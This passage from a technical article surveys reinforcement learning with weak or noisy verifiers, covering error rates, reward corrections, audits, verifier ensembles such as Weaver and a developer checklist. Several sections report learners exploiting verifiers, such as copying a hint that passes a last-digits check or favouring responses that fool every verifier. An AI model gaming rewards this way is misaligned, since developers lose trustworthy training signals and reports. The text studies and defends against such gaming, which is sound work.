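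Without an answer key, the learner's rewards were based on its own responses. One reward, majority voting, favoured the most common answer among those responses, and another favoured confidence. Only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics improved under majority voting. Qwen2.5-3B got better at science for a while, but collapsed after 500 steps as it settled on a single output, which majority voting rewards because identical responses always agree. The confidence reward led to collapse in every setting.

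The Llama learners failed even though their responses were more varied than Qwen's. In mathematics, their weakness was that their reasoning often did not support their answers, according to a language model that rated them. That measure did not separate the learners in the other subjects, where the best predictor was the variety among only those responses whose reasoning supported the answer. This combined measure needs testing on other learners, especially because the Llama models had been instruction-tuned and the Qwen models had not.

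An attempt to repair Llama3.2-3B provides better evidence about causes. The researchers started from the version without instruction tuning and trained some copies on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned copies on 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. With eight training problems, or with majority voting, only the copies trained on reasoning traces improved substantially. With 70 per cent of labels wrong, the traces helped only copies that had also trained on the extra mathematical text. Copies that had both did best in every setting.

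This supports preparing the learner before exposing it to a weak supervisor, although the evidence comes from one 3B model and one subject. The preparation also relied on trusted supervision, because the researchers kept only traces that ended in correct answers.

### A small model with a narrow job

A small model can add information if it handles only the cases that another supervisor tends to get wrong. Huang and colleagues, for example, used one to recheck answers that a comparison rule had rejected. For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 mathematics answers that one such rule had rejected. Two large language models both classified 87,000 of them (38.5 per cent) as correct, and a manual check of 200 of those 87,000 found one error. The most common causes of wrong rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation.

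The 38.5 per cent is the share of rejected answers that are correct, which can differ from the share of all correct answers that the rule rejects. Suppose a rule accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and all 600 are correct. If 38.5 per cent of the 400 rejected answers are also correct, the rule has rejected 154 of the 754 correct answers, or about 20 per cent.

Rejecting correct responses does the most harm early in training. At that stage, the rule marked every response wrong on about half of the problems, while the large models did so on 35 per cent. GRPO gets no signal from such problems, so the rule prevented it from learning from some that the learner had solved.

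Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on the large models' verdicts and had it review only the answers that the rule rejected. This review added 6 per cent to the cost of training. Let t be the share of wrongly rejected answers that the reviewer restores, and f the share of rightly rejected answers that it lets through. The review changes J by

(1 − TPR) · t − (1 − FPR) · f

where TPR and FPR are the rule's own rates. If the rule accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 1 per cent of wrong ones, a reviewer with t at 0.90 and f at 0.05 raises J from 0.79 to 0.92. If the rule already accepts 95 per cent of correct answers, the same reviewer lowers J slightly, because it lets through more mistakes than it restores correct answers.

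Experiments with this reviewer fit the formula. Xu and colleagues trained on problems where the rule had wrongly rejected answers. Adding the reviewer raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.8 to 54.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.2 to 60.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the gain came from a benchmark whose answers are hard to check. On the other three, the average gains were only 0.2 and 1.6 points respectively, though the rule graded those benchmarks and may have rejected some correct answers.

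Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, used the same 1.5B reviewer on problems whose answers are easy to check. Three of the four learners did worse on average with the rule and reviewer than with the rule alone. All four did even worse when a language model judged every answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 41.1 with the rule alone, 39.3 with the rule and reviewer, and 29.6 with the judge.

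The learner can also exploit a reviewer's false acceptances, as happened with the 1.5B verifier that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned. Measuring f on an initial test set therefore does not guarantee that the reviewer will remain useful.

### Averages that hide a group

An average error rate can be misleading for every group it covers. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, studied a rule that accepts an answer only if it exactly matches the answer key. They gave three models 80 school mathematics problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, and sampled eight answers to each problem.

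For Qwen3-8B, the rule rejected 64.2 per cent of the correct answers in Japanese, 12.2 per cent in English and 7.3 per cent in Chinese. The average of these rates, 28 per cent, is less than half the Japanese rate and more than twice the English one. The rule accepted no wrong answers, so J was 0.36 in Japanese and 0.88 in English.

The rule rejected 308 correct Japanese answers, 307 of them because they put the number in angle brackets. For Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate was highest in English, where the rule rejected about 34 per cent of correct answers, again mostly because of one formatting pattern. The error rate therefore depends on the learner as well as the language. A fixed set of test answers in many formats did not reveal these differences, because the rule's error rates on it were within one percentage point of each other in all three languages.

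Zhou and colleagues warn that such a rule would suppress correct reasoning in Japanese. With GRPO the effect is less direct, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer has brackets. If only some answers have them, training favours correct answers without brackets and discourages equally correct ones with them. In one training run with the exact-match rule, accuracy rose from 64.7 to 73.5 per cent, but the large difference in reward errors between languages remained.

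The supervisor here is a rule, but a small judge could have similar trouble with a language, subject or writing style. A developer can detect this by calculating J separately for each group of the learner's own responses. Zhou and colleagues flag a language if the supervisor rejects more than 30 per cent of correct answers in that language and the best and worst languages differ by more than 20 percentage points.

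### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows the supervisor's error rates can adjust the rewards. The backward correction in Cai and colleagues' paper replaces each observed reward with

(observed reward − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the earlier supervisor, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, an acceptance becomes (1 − 0.30)/0.60, or about 1.17, and a rejection becomes (0 − 0.30)/0.60, or −0.50. A correct response then receives 0.90 × 1.17 − 0.10 × 0.50 = 1 on average, and an incorrect response receives 0.30 × 1.17 − 0.70 × 0.50 = 0. A perfect supervisor would give the same averages.

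The correction removes the average effect of the noise but makes each reward more variable. Individual rewards remain wrong, and their errors grow as J shrinks. The difference between the rewards for an acceptance and a rejection is 1/J, which is 1.67 in this example and would be 10 if J were 0.1.

The forward correction avoids this division. It weights the update from an accepted response by 1 − TPR and the update from a rejected response by −TPR. With the same supervisor, these weights are 0.10 and −0.90. Correct responses then have an average weight of 0.90 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.90 = 0, and incorrect responses have an average weight of 0.30 × 0.10 − 0.70 × 0.90 = −0.60. Training therefore makes incorrect responses less likely, which makes correct ones more likely. The weights depend only on the TPR, which is often easier to estimate than the FPR.

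Standard GRPO standardises rewards within each group, which cancels the backward correction completely. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become 1.17, 1.17, −0.50 and −0.50, but the advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1. It cancels the forward weights in the same way. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the standardisation and pass the corrected values directly to the update.

Even without standardisation, a correction with a single pair of error rates barely changes the average direction of training, because when J is positive, purely random errors only weaken the signal. The backward correction restores the signal to full strength, much as a higher learning rate would, and also restores its weight relative to any KL penalty.

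Using a separate rate for each language would help more. For Qwen3-8B, an accepted answer would count as 1/0.36, or about 2.8, in Japanese and 1/0.88, or about 1.1, in English. This would restore the balance between the languages but not remove the preference for answers without brackets.

The results are nevertheless encouraging. The table gives Cai and colleagues' average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with the 1.5B reviewer also providing the estimate of the TPR:

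| Learner | Before training | Rule alone | Rule and reviewer | With forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Another test used a supervisor whose errors depended on the format of the answer. It accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers, and it rejected 5 per cent of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45 per cent of those in other formats. Without correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.6, below its score before training. It averaged 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward one.

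A change in update strength can hardly explain so large a difference. The corrected runs also dropped the division by each group's standard deviation. The forward version gives every response a non-zero weight even when the supervisor accepts or rejects the whole group, whereas standard GRPO would ignore that group. Runs with these changes but without the correction would show how much of the gain comes from knowing the error rates.

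Both corrections assume that the rates stay the same, but training can change them. Cai and colleagues keep their estimate of the TPR current by sending a random sample of rejected answers to the reviewer throughout training. Suppose the rule accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and the reviewer judges 8 of a random 40 rejected answers correct. At that rate, about 80 of the 400 rejections are wrong, so the estimated TPR is 600/680, or 0.88. This estimate assumes that every answer the rule accepts is correct, and it depends on the accuracy of the reviewer's verdicts.

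Overestimating the supervisor's errors makes the backward correction less stable because it reduces the denominator. The forward correction barely changed over a range of estimates, as expected when a mistaken TPR adds the same small amount to every weight. Neither correction can correct for a blind spot that the learner has found. In the earlier example, J fell from 0.85 to −0.07 during training, so dividing by the old value would still leave training moving in the wrong direction.

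### Using audits to find accepted mistakes

Error rates measure how many mistakes a supervisor accepts but don't identify them. As discussed earlier, Moya and colleagues prove that a training record cannot reveal accepted mistakes. They also prove that, for the same reason, even a developer who knows that some mistakes were accepted cannot use the record to guarantee a correct verdict on any particular accepted response.

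These are worst-case results. The proofs rule out a general method that separates correct responses from accepted mistakes without information beyond the supervisor's verdicts. A developer may have such information, for example by knowing that no valid solution can be empty.

An audit supplies the missing information by comparing an accepted response with a trusted label. When an audit finds a mistake, Moya and colleagues change the update to lower the probability of that response. On its own, this correction could also suppress correct responses that share the incorrect one's style or reasoning.

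They therefore remove any part of the correction that lies along the direction in which training raises the supervisor's reward. Suppose a model has two weights, training on the reward moves it in the direction (1, 0), and the audit correction is (−0.4, −0.6). Removing the first component leaves (0, −0.6). To a first approximation, the remaining correction doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate rises. If the supervisor accepts every correct response, any probability the correction takes from accepted mistakes must then go to correct responses.

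The learner in the experiment was Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The supervisor checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of responses, of which 30 per cent were correct and another 30 per cent were wrong but would pass the supervisor's check.

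| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% |
| With audit correction | A quarter | 95.2% |
| With audit correction | All | 97.2% |

Under GRPO alone, the supervisor accepted 99.4 per cent of responses. The results with audits, averaged over five seeds, show that labels for a minority of responses can be enough. But the task had one obvious exploit, which was common from the start, and the audits were always right. A rare exploit would appear in few audits until the learner had begun to use it.

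Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses is also a lot of work. If a run produces 200,000 responses and the supervisor accepts half, the developer would have to audit 25,000. Fewer audits can still push training in the right direction if the developer chooses them at random and gives each one more weight, but a small sample makes the correction noisy. The audits also have to continue throughout training, because a correction that counters early mistakes may not work on later ones.

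### Combining weak supervisors

Several weak supervisors together can be more reliable than any one of them if they make different mistakes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Weaver to combine 33 reward models and judges. Weaver turns every score into a yes or no, then gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers.

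Weaver estimates these accuracies mostly from how often the verifiers agree. If π is the share of responses that are correct, and the verifiers' errors are independent, the chance that verifiers i and j both accept a response is

π · TPRᵢ · TPRⱼ + (1 − π) · FPRᵢ · FPRⱼ

Weaver estimates π from labels for about 1 per cent of the questions. It then finds the error rates that best reproduce the observed agreement between every pair of verifiers. Most verifiers have to do better than chance, or the method may confuse accurate verifiers with those that are usually wrong. In one test, dropping verifiers that accepted or rejected nearly everything raised the average score from 79.4 to 85.2.

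Weaver picked a correct response 87.7 per cent of the time, averaged over four benchmarks, when choosing from 100 responses by Llama 3.3 70B. The first response was correct 68.4 per cent of the time, and the most common answer 72.2 per cent. Choosing by the simple average of scores from ten highly ranked reward models gave a correct response 69.1 per cent of the time.

The method depends on the verifiers not all making the same mistakes. Suppose half of all responses are correct, and three verifiers each accept 80 per cent of correct responses and 20 per cent of wrong ones. If their errors are independent and all three accept a response, it is 98.5 per cent likely to be correct. If they always make the same mistakes, it is only 80 per cent likely to be correct, because the second and third verifiers add no information.

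Weaver would overestimate the accuracy of judges that make the same mistakes. Two judges that are each right 80 per cent of the time should agree on 68 per cent of responses if their mistakes are independent. If they make identical mistakes, they agree on every response, which under the assumption of independence would be possible only if both were always right or both were always wrong.

Real verifiers fall between these extremes. In *Weaver*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen report that on difficult science questions, the collective verdict was right 91 per cent of the time when at least 20 verifiers agreed, and 48 per cent when they split evenly. Agreement was useful evidence there, but each added verifier helped less than the one before. They attribute this partly to correlated biases on hard examples.

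The Weaver paper tests the method only for choosing among finished responses and leaves its use in training to future work. Training would make it harder to assume that verifiers make mistakes independently, because a learner can come to favour responses that fool every verifier at once. Verifiers from different developers may share fewer mistakes, but anyone using them has to measure this by counting how often they accept the same wrong responses.

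### A check for developers

Anyone training with a weak supervisor needs a reference reward for at least a sample of responses. With one, the following steps would catch most of the failures described so far:

1. Before the run, collect several hundred responses from the learner itself and score them with both the supervisor and the reference reward. Calculate the TPR, the FPR and J, both overall and for each language, format, subject and level of difficulty. If J is near zero or negative in any large group, repair the supervisor or leave that group out.
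2. Try to fool the supervisor with empty, padded and confidently worded wrong answers. If it is a reader, measure its closed-book accuracy and check whether it is simply copying stated answers.
3. Check that the learner already solves some of the problems and that its reasoning supports its answers. If not, train it on trusted worked solutions first.
4. Set aside some problems for deciding when to stop and others for the final test, and score both only with the reference reward. With 400 problems and a score near 70 per cent, the standard error is about 2.3 points, so a change of a point or two means little.
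5. During the run, compare the supervisor's reward with the reference score on the first set of held-out problems. Also track response length and the share of groups in which every reward is the same. Read a sample of responses whenever the reward jumps.
6. At every evaluation, audit a new random sample of accepted and rejected responses and recalculate J. If 300 accepted responses contain no mistakes, the true share of mistakes among accepted responses is probably below 1 per cent, but a rarer exploit could still be spreading.
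7. Stop if the reward keeps rising while the held-out reference score falls by more than chance would explain, and go back to the best checkpoint. Stop as well if both have levelled off, since further training is unlikely to help. If J on new responses reaches zero or below, pause the run and repair the supervisor before continuing.
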